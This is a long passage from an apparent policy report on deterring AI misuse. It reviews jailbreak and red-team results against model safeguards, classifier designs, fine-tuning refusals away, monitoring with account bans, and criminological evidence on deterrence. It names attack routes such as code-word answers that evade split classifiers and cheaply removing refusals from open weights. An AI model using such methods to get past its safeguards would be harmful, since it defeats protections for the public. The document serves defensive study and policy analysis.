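Developers can't escape in this way, and an audit trail can show what they did and when they learned of a problem. But they write these records themselves, so the threat of exposure depends on outsiders being able to see the originals and question staff. Anthropic agreed to give METR records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks, with an option to extend.

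Anthropic found the January incident while preparing for METR's review, so the preparation has already improved its own search. It is harder to say whether the prospect of an outside review also makes a developer more careful beforehand, because all four incidents took place before Anthropic had agreed to this review.

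## Tests of refusals, filters and access limits

Refusals, filters and access limits can stop people who would never be identified through logs or watermarks. But they have to work when someone makes a request, even if that person is trying hard to get past them. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from developers and outside testers who attack the safeguards.

### How the safeguards work

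Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many examples of harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. This makes refusal very likely, but unusual wording can still produce a harmful answer. A jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons.

Classifiers, the AI programs behind most filters, add another barrier. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Attackers have exploited this separation, for example by getting the model to answer in code words that look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's remedy, an "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. Running it on every conversation would take a lot of computation,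 so a probe screens everything first. The probe needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the model already calculates as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and their combined score determines whether the system stops the answer.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Nobody can then recover the knowledge just by switching off a filter. However, Clifford notes that this works only before training, so a developer can't use it to repair a finished model.

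Restricted release limits who can use a model at all. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but offered Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards, only to trusted organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Later that month OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before its general release, because the US government had asked for time to evaluate it.

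### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's early results suggested that classifiers blocked far more attacks than refusal training did. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tried a sample of testers' attack prompts on several versions of a model. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, and about 14% after refusal training. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

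Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards.

To evaluate the newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues had testers look for a single method that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A method that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk flaw.

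| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. This is a good result, but it depends on very few discoveries. If the final system were no stronger than the oldest one, testers would have been expected to find about four flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance.

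Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of that older design, in the first row, had a rate of only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is clearer, because the final system needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the rebuilt one.

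### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes its attempts to defeat leading companies' safeguards. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but breaking the safeguards had become much harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting one model to help with biological misuse. For a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method.

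This progress was uneven. A model with strong safeguards against requests about biology could have weak ones against other requests, and simple, widely known methods still worked on some new models. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them.

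Later results are similar. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares four companies' models. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

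If one model refuses to help a scammer or terrorist, they can try another, so the public's protection depends largely on whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards. Improving the best safeguards may only send determined offenders to other models. Strengthening the weakest would protect the public more, and FAR.AI argues that this requires no new science, since other companies already use the necessary defences.

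Attackers can also improve their chances by persisting. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In late 2026 it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and nobody closed the account, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success with Neon and a 25% chance with Astra. The network company Cisco found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single message but 24.7% over a longer conversation. Some other models, including Amazon's Nova, resisted attacks better in long conversations than in short ones.

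### Testers and determined attackers

Testers often have advantages that real attackers lack. When UK AISI tested an OpenAI system's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute versions of the model with some protections removed, let it read the safety monitor's reasoning, and switched off some enforcement. A real attacker would not have had this help and might have lost their account early on. The institute also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

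Real attackers can also spend months on one model, keep what they find secret, or pass it on to people who could never have found it. Paid testers may also miss what others can find. None of the testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts from outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A test that finds no jailbreak therefore puts a rough lower limit on the skill and time an attacker needs, but it is little evidence that the system would withstand a well-funded government.

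But a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily produce a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods while asking Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. UK AISI's results show whether a model complies, but not whether its instructions are accurate or whether a novice could follow them.

These tests also can't show how many people would give up. Deterrence by denial depends on how offenders react to repeated refusals, but testers are paid to continue. Results go out of date because developers change their safeguards after release. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's defences in response to the six-hour jailbreak, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

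### When anyone can download a similar model

Most of these safeguards fail once someone can download a model with the same abilities. The user can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals. Clifford cites a study in which researchers trained the refusals out of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them today will keep working.

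Removing dangerous training data is more promising for open-weight models, because a user has to teach the model what it never learned. Some developers have cited this when justifying an open release. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested the method on models that work with proteins. Filtering reduced the dangerous abilities and largely spared the useful ones, but further training could restore the dangerous ones. The method therefore makes misuse harder, especially for people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model.

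Access limits on the best models lose their effect for a similar reason. In its 2025 report, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. With that lag, an ability a company restricts in January could be available to everyone between May and September. Other closed models catch up too. By early July 2026, the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool that it said matched Mythos in cyber ability.

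AI may also help people rebuild what a developer withholds. Some biologists publish a description of an AI tool but keep the tool private, partly to prevent misuse. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. Keeping a tool private provides less protection as agents get better at recreating it.

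The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why limits of this kind can't last. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper to match. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. Governments can therefore hope to track who is building the most advanced models, but not everyone who might use last year's abilities. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

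Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They could use it to help power companies and hospitals fix their networks, stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines, and screen orders for dangerous materials. On this view, a safeguard that holds for only eight months is still worthwhile if defenders use that time to prepare. She admits that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast or if the defences prove hard to build. UK AISI makes much the same case for strong safeguards on the leading models.

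The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. A software company can repair a known flaw within weeks, so a short delay may be enough. A new vaccine or a hospital's replacement computers can take years. Fraud may have no equivalent repair, because it relies on a person trusting the scammer.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks help with attribution as well as prevention, so a provider can reserve its riskiest abilities for customers the police could find. Several developers now give some customers more access than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company can reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ordinary users could have the model review their code for flaws but not write programs to exploit them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches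 GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that approved members of a programme called Daybreak would later get more access. Astra is also more cautious with users whose accounts OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, which requires a record of what an account has done but not necessarily its owner's name.

A provider that doesn't know who its customers are can only restrict access crudely. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government barred non-citizens from using it and Mythos. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Better identity checks would have let US citizens keep their access, but citizenship is a poor guide to who intends to break into a network.

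### Catching users instead of perfecting refusals

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that a developer can prevent catastrophes even if its model is fairly easy to jailbreak, as most models were when the paper was written, in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Its main example is a small group of amateurs who want to make a biological weapon and need hundreds of answers from an AI model. The developer only needs to notice one of the requests and exclude the group before it has enough answers.

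Redwood Research suggests removing advanced biology from the ordinary model and offering it through a separate, more expensive service that requires customers to prove their identity. Several AI monitors would look for suspicious requests, and human experts would read the worst ones. If the experts found evidence of a planned attack, the developer would permanently ban the customer and inform the FBI.

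Suppose the monitors catch a given dangerous request only 5% of the time, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching him before he finishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The result depends heavily on the number of requests. An attacker who needs only ten answers has a 60% chance of escaping notice, and Redwood Research acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough. The calculation also assumes that each request gives the monitors an independent chance to catch him. If one attacker in ten finds a wording that the monitors never recognise, the overall chance of catching an attacker falls to about 89%, however many requests he makes. If 200 people tried, about one would succeed even if each had a 99.4% chance of being caught. Redwood Research would close the service or tighten the checks once the FBI had more than three open cases.

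The weakest assumption is that catching someone stops him. If he can open a new account after each ban, he will lose an account about every 20 requests and need about six accounts to get his 100 answers. At an invented price of $20 each, the accounts would cost him $120. Only the police could then stop him. If each discovery had a 10% chance of leading to a prompt arrest, his overall risk of being stopped would be 39%, not 99.4%.

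Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, because he needs another convincing identity each time. But criminals can buy stolen documents or recruit someone with a clean record, and resellers of AI access may not ask for a name. AI could also make fake identities cheaper. UK AISI's tests of whether models could copy themselves across the internet include passing a bank's identity checks. The best models' success rate on 11 of these test tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, though the tasks were simplified and covered other skills too.

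A banned user could take his remaining questions to another company. Bans work best when only a few well-guarded models can help and their developers tell one another whom they have banned. Redwood Research acknowledges that its approach does nothing about open-weight models.

The plan can tolerate more failures for ordinary cybercrime than for biological weapons. Redwood Research estimates that keeping the damage from cybercrime below $100 million might require limiting a model to about 100,000 answers to criminal requests, whereas a few hundred could be too many for biological weapons. But it doubts that providers could require identification from every customer of a general-purpose model, and admits that bans would be weak without it. It suggests estimating the total damage and introducing identity checks if the damage becomes too high.

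### Refused users and watched users

The misuse-use tradeoff applies to both stronger filters and closer monitoring, though they burden honest people in different ways. Filters block some of their requests, and monitoring lets strangers read their requests.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, can matter, because the refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles the misuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts in three groups: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and harmless or nearly harmless topics. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the last group in October 2026 and 57% in early November. That group includes borderline questions, so it is a harder test than a typical biologist's requests, but a vaccine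 researcher would still have good reason to use another model.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before, but OpenAI concedes that they also hinder legitimate users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Monitoring lets a provider refuse fewer requests, but more people lose their privacy. In Redwood Research's example, human reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a biology service. A scientist who asks 1,000 ordinary questions a year would then have a 63% chance that a stranger reads at least one of them, and the chance is higher for someone who studies dangerous viruses. The provider also holds a copy of her passport, which hackers could steal. Redwood Research thinks users of powerful models should not expect privacy, much as they wouldn't for emails to a contractor. Clifford points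 out that providers can study general patterns of misuse without reading individual conversations, but they can't tell from a general pattern which account to close.

A separate biology service limits both burdens to the people who need it, and everyone else can use the ordinary model without proving their identity. Cybersecurity is harder to separate because legitimate and criminal questions look so similar. A provider can reserve the most advanced tasks for approved customers, but below that level it still has to refuse or monitor many ordinary programmers.

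## Field studies of crime: DNA databases, takedowns and warnings

Tests of watermarks, logs and filters show what the tools can do, but not whether the risk of being identified changes offenders' behaviour. Criminologists have studied that question for decades, first in ordinary crime and more recently in cybercrime.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have much stronger evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, a review of research since the 1960s. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on another Nagin essay, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Even very harsh sentences do little to deter offenders who think they are unlikely to be caught.

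Researchers agree less about how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, after the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its severity. Nagin finds its role unclear even in theory, because a person who expects to go to prison may reasonably want to get it over with. Tyler adds that people's estimates of their risk often, but not always, affect how often they break rules.

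"Certainty" in this research mainly means the chance of arrest. Police who identify a burglar can usually arrest him, so the studies rarely separate identification from arrest. Nagin also suggests that certainty matters more than severity partly because getting caught has informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval, whatever the sentence. A scammer whose friends and employer are all scammers would face few of those consequences.

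The size of the effect is uncertain too. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, cite estimates that hiring 10% more police reduces crime by anything from 1% to 20%. The most precise of these suggest about 7% fewer murders, 6% fewer robberies and 2% fewer burglaries. But police can also reduce crime without identifying anyone, for example when a patrol interrupts a burglary or makes it impractical, so these studies don't show how much of the fall comes from fear of identification.

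### Denmark's DNA database

A DNA database is a much closer test of attribution, because it only helps the police identify offenders after a crime. Anker and colleagues studied the effects of Denmark's 2005 expansion of its database.

Before the reform, the police could register only people suspected of serious crimes such as murder, rape or robbery, and only if they needed the DNA for that case. The new law let them register anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, including burglary and simple assault. The law took effect in May, but summer holidays left the police short of staff and delayed the change. The share of charged men who entered the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October.

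The study compares men charged in the two years before that summer with those charged in the two years after. It covers 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30. The two groups were similar enough that their ages, incomes, criminal records and other characteristics predicted the same rate of reoffending. Any sudden difference between them therefore probably came from the database.

Within a year, 15.3% of the men charged before the reform had committed another crime that led to a conviction. Registration reduced that share by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, among the men who entered the database because of the reform. The reform added only about 35 of every 100 charged men to the database, so the fall across all charged men was about 2.3 points.

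As a check, Anker and colleagues pretended that the reform had happened in other years, and found no significant effect. After the real reform, crimes reported to the police also fell by around 5%, and burglaries by 5% to 10%, which suggests that offenders were committing fewer crimes rather than just hiding them better.

DNA registration reduced reoffending by 71% among men facing their first charge and by 30% among those with earlier charges. Most of the effect came from men aged 18 to 23.

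The gap in reoffending between registered and unregistered men also narrowed, from 7.5 percentage points after two years to 4.7 after three. The three-year gap is about an eighth of the original reoffending rate, and the estimate is statistically weaker. Some of the narrowing may come from the comparison itself, because unregistered men who reoffended could enter the database later. The men's fear of being caught may also have faded.

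### Separating deterrence from detection

Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence because a DNA database helps the police solve more crimes, so convictions could stay level even if offenders committed fewer. Anker and colleagues solved this problem by using the time a DNA test takes.

The Danish police had to allow about four weeks for a DNA result, so a database match could not have led them to anyone they charged within three weeks of a crime. A fall in these quick charges therefore shows that men committed fewer crimes. Changes in slower charges reflect both deterrence and the extra crimes that DNA helped to solve.

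A hypothetical example shows how to separate deterrence from detection. Suppose a group of men would commit 100 crimes, of which the police would solve 25 quickly and 15 slowly. After the men are added to the database, they commit only 80. Quick charges fall by a fifth, from 25 to 20, because of deterrence. Slow charges would also fall by a fifth, from 15 to 12, but they stay at 15 because DNA matches solve three more cases, which is the detection effect.

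The real data followed this pattern. Registration reduced the share of men who reoffended and were quickly charged by 5.7 percentage points, or 43%, while the share charged slowly hardly changed. The method assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes by the same proportion. Anker and colleagues calculate that a 20% difference between these two effects would change their final estimate by only about 10%.

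That final estimate is an elasticity of −2.7, which means that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduces crime by 2.7%. The 1% is relative, such as a rise from 40% to 40.4%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Without registration, each man would have committed an estimated 1.63 crimes over three years, including those the police never solved. Registration prevented 0.52 of them, a fall of 32%.
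2. The police normally solved 39.9% of crimes, leaving out minor ones such as bicycle theft. Registration led them to solve an extra 0.077 crimes per man. That is 4.7% of the original 1.63 crimes, which raises the chance of detection by about 12% in relative terms.
3. Dividing the 32% fall in crime by the 12% rise in detection gives 2.7.

The second step compares the extra solved crimes with the number of crimes the men would have committed without registration. Using the smaller number they did commit would make the rise in detection about 17% and the elasticity about −1.8. Either way, crime fell by a larger percentage than detection rose.

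This figure can't be applied directly to AI misuse. The Danish police started from a detection rate of about 40%, while Third Way estimated that the arrest rate for computer crime in the United States was roughly 0.3%. A 12% improvement would raise that to 0.34%, an increase too small for most scammers to notice.

### Who was in the Danish study

An earlier study by Doleac found smaller effects from DNA databases in the United States. It covered people convicted of serious crimes who had recently left prison, whereas the Danish study covered anyone facing a fairly serious charge, including first-time offenders, who responded most strongly. Doleac's estimates also combine deterrence with detection, so they understate deterrence because DNA helped to solve more crimes.

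The Danish men were unusually easy to deter by identification. The police already had their names, and the study included only residents of Denmark. Each registered man also knew the police had his DNA, because he had given them the sample. He may even have overestimated his risk of being caught, perhaps because of crime shows on television, as Anker and colleagues suggest.

Offenders also find it hard to avoid leaving DNA behind. A burglar can wear gloves to hide his fingerprints, but people shed skin cells constantly, and cleaning them all up takes a lot of planning. Matches between offenders and crime scenes rose sharply after the reform, so most offenders evidently did not clean up all their DNA. A text watermark is more like a fingerprint than like DNA in this respect, because a user can remove it by having another model rewrite the text.

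### Arrests and takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

Online offenders often expect the police to ignore them. The best-studied example is the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, largely to young people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Buying or selling them is illegal in most countries. Researchers can count many of the attacks with decoy computers that look useful to the attackers but don't pass the traffic on.

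Arrests alone made little difference. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) identified 45 arrests in five police campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, produced no statistically significant change in the number of attacks. Sentences had no consistent effect either, and longer ones did not seem to deter more than shorter ones.

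Interviews and chat messages help explain why. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe from arrest. Customers and small operators assumed that the police had more important things to do, and most of them were right. Operators who heard about a conviction tended to think that the convicted person had made a mistake they themselves would avoid.

Police had more success when they closed the websites. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, found that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018 that seized 15 domains and included three arrests. An earlier takedown of one large booter, Webstresser, reduced attacks by about a fifth for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled at the same time, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the takedown.

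The police then tried a larger campaign. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses web traffic, four sets of attack records and the booters' chat channels to track two waves of seizures.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters affected | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
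| Change in attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

Most of the returning booters used nearly the same name, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the sites police had seized. The total number of attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which made up more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and smaller new services appeared.

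Vu and colleagues treat even the six-week fall as an upper limit on the effect of the first wave, because two of the four sets of records also show a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

A takedown both threatens people and removes a service. Customers may therefore stop attacking only because they can't find another seller, which is prevention rather than deterrence. But there are some signs of deterrence. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. One operator wrote that the income was risky and that more police action was coming, and others tried to sell their source code or looked for legitimate programming work. On a large hacking forum, people seemed more afraid of arrest than five years earlier.

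Many of the customers were not hard to trace. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a warning page that logged their internet addresses. Only about 2% of visits came through a known proxy, a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The logged addresses would often have given investigators a place to start, though an address alone doesn't identify a person. Investigators usually pursued the operators instead, because they believed most customers were minors.

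### Police adverts

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) used a cheaper method aimed at people who had not yet bought an attack. When people aged 16 to 24 in the UK searched Google for booters, the NCA showed them adverts saying that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds.

*Booting the Booters* compares attacks on targets in the UK and the US, with both countries indexed to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, attacks were rising in both, with a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope increased to 6.8 but the UK slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on UK targets stayed level for about six months. They started rising again in August, soon after the adverts stopped.

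The records show where the victims were, not the attackers, but this is a limited problem because online games usually match players from the same country. The adverts ran only in Britain, so something else that happened there at the same time could explain the result. Similar police adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, according to Vu and colleagues.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making people recalculate their risk of punishment. Many beginners believed that booters were practically legal and learned otherwise from the adverts. This effect is hard to separate from fear, since a police advert also suggests that the police are watching. One former operator said he quit after American law enforcement sent him a personal message, because it was frightening to learn that someone was actively watching him.

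Other warnings have affected people about to do something dubious. NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), a review by a Dutch crime research institute, describes an experiment in which deterrent banners halved visits to a site with "barely legal" pornography. An AI provider could warn a user whose first suspicious request looks like curiosity about fraud. The warning would probably do little to deter a professional scammer, who already knows that fraud is illegal.

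### Warnings to intruders

Researchers have also tested warnings on people who had already broken the law. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one with 86 computers set up for hackers to break into and the other with 502. Only some of the computers showed intruders a warning banner.

The banner shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or break in less often. Criminologists call this pattern restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to reduce their risk. The banner shortened repeated intrusions less on computers with fast internet connections, which may be more valuable to hackers.

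A later experiment looked at what intruders did once inside. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports that a warning banner reduced the number of harmful commands from intruders with ordinary access, but not from those with administrator powers. Intruders with those powers can often delete a computer's logs, which may be one reason they ignored the threat. Skilled intruders may also be more determined.

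CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime programmes, classes the banners as ineffective. In the later experiment, the banner had no significant effect on how likely intruders overall were to look through files or change who could use them. The banner did shorten visits in the first study, but an intruder may need only a few minutes to steal a password.

These experiments have an advantage over the studies of takedowns and adverts, because the researchers randomly chose which computers showed the banner. Their weakness is that the threat was vague. A banner doesn't show an intruder that anyone knows who he is, and he may have seen the same wording on many other computers without facing consequences.

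### Sanctions on Bitcoin addresses

A government can also publish an offender's name and cryptocurrency addresses. The US Treasury has included such addresses in its sanctions list since 2018, and Americans generally may not deal with anyone on the list. The Treasury can order a bank to freeze an account, but nobody can freeze a Bitcoin address in the same way, so the sanctions rely on deterring other people from dealing with its owner.

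Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, tracked 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses were on the sanctions list, most often for cybercrime. More than half were in China or Russia. After the sanctions, 21 of the 43 received no more money at the listed addresses, and 25 sent none from them. Seven moved money within a week of being sanctioned.

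The amounts suggest a larger effect. Addresses linked to cybercrime moved about $8.3 billion before the sanctions and about $3 million afterwards. For drug dealing, the total fell from $120 million to $8 million. But the earlier totals cover each address's whole history up to the sanctions, while the later ones may cover only a few months.

The study also does not show how many of the owners stopped, because it follows only the listed addresses and anyone can create a new Bitcoin address in seconds. Some of the listed addresses may already have been out of use, and there is no comparison with similar addresses that were not sanctioned. The result is more informative about the owners who carried on, because they kept using addresses that the US government had publicly linked to them.

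These owners rarely tried to hide where the money went next, as far as researchers could tell. Researchers could identify only about 8% of the addresses the owners paid directly. Of those, 97% belonged to exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and only one belonged to a mixer, a service that disguises the origin of funds. The rest may belong to people who hide their money better. Governments can also fine or close an exchange, even if they can't arrest its customer. Exchanges that refuse the money make the crime less profitable, which is deterrence by denial.

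### Being known, being reachable and believing the threat

The offenders in these studies differed in three ways that affect whether identification can deter them.

| Group | Did the authorities know who they were? | Could the police reach them? | Did they have reason to believe the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish men in the DNA database | Yes | Yes | Yes, they had given the police a sample |
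| Customers of booters | Usually not, but many were traceable | Often, but police rarely tried | Not much, unless the police contacted them |
| Hackers who saw a banner | No | Unknown | Not much, because the warning was general |
| Owners of sanctioned Bitcoin addresses | Yes | Often not | Yes for the sanctions, less so for arrest |

The Bitcoin owners show that knowing someone's name is not enough when the police can't reach them. The police could have reached many booter customers, but few of those customers expected it. The British adverts appear to have changed that expectation, or at least the belief that booters were legal, without making the police any better at tracing people.

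The studies can't show how much each condition contributes, because the groups also differ in age, motive and type of crime. The studies also measure different outcomes, since the Danish study follows individual men and the booter studies count all attacks. If a takedown frightened 1,000 customers into stopping and 1,000 newcomers replaced them, the number of attacks would stay the same even though the threat had worked. Similarly, deterring people from using AI for scams makes the public no safer if a new scammer replaces each one who quits.

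Belief is probably the easiest condition for an AI provider to change. The provider can tell customers that it keeps logs and reports serious crimes, and it can publicise cases in which a report led to an arrest. Identity verification would help with the first condition, but the provider has little control over the second.

AI customers who have proved their identity and live within reach of the police would be more like the Danish men than the booter customers are. But the Danish police were solving about 40% of crimes before they expanded the database, so registered men had good reason to expect that a match would lead to a charge. If an AI provider's reports rarely lead to anything, its customers will eventually learn that.

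## What followed when governments named and charged state hackers

Hackers who work for a government are usually safe from foreign police while they stay in their own country. The United States has still charged dozens of them since 2014. The later conduct of these hackers and their employers is the best evidence on whether identification restrains people whom courts can't reach, including state hackers who use AI.

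A government that has worked out who broke into a network can publicly blame a state, as the FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014 for the attack on Sony Pictures. It can also charge individual hackers, or impose sanctions that freeze their foreign assets and bar companies from dealing with them. Its military or intelligence agencies can disrupt the hackers' work, often in secret, for instance by breaking into the servers they use.

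Charges require more evidence than an accusation. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) explains that US prosecutors have to convince a judge or a grand jury (a panel of citizens) that there is probable cause, and be ready to prove the case in open court. They also have to name people, which is harder than naming a country. When they don't expect an arrest, they use the charges mainly to publish their evidence.

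### Who was charged and who was arrested

Hinck and Maurer count 24 cases brought by May 2019 against 93 foreign nationals for state-linked hacking or online propaganda. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Police had arrested only 6% of the people charged.

The five arrests that Hinck and Maurer describe all took place outside the country the hacker worked for: two in Canada and one each in Germany, Turkey and the United States. Several of the five were proxies, people who help a state's hackers without being its officers. Officers can sometimes avoid prosecution even when they are caught abroad. In April 2018 the Dutch caught four members of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, who had come to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They carried diplomatic passports and the United States had no charges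 ready, so the Dutch expelled them.

Ordinary cybercriminals are easier to catch than state-backed hackers. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, counted 39 US indictments of foreign hackers, with 120 defendants. The 25 indictments of criminals led to 13 arrests, extraditions or convictions, while the 14 indictments of state-backed hackers led to two. The project counts a case as state-backed only if the indictment mentions a state, so its figures differ from Hinck and Maurer's.

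### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

The most cited success began on May 19, 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. China called the charges a fabrication. In June, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American military aircraft. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took this arrest more seriously than the charges.

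In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and by September his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On September 25 he and President Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others do so. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying.

The security company FireEye had been tracking 72 groups that it believed were Chinese. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The table shows how many break-ins were active in a given month. Most of the figures come from Nguyen's dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), and were read from FireEye's chart. The early 2015 figure comes from The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the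 West*.

| Month | Active intrusions | What happened that month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 55 | |
| February 2014 | 56 | |
| April 2014 | 72 | |
| May 2014 | 57 | US charges against five officers |
| June 2014 | 54 | Su Bin's arrest |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | |
| September 2015 | 10 | Obama-Xi agreement |
| May 2016 | 3 | |

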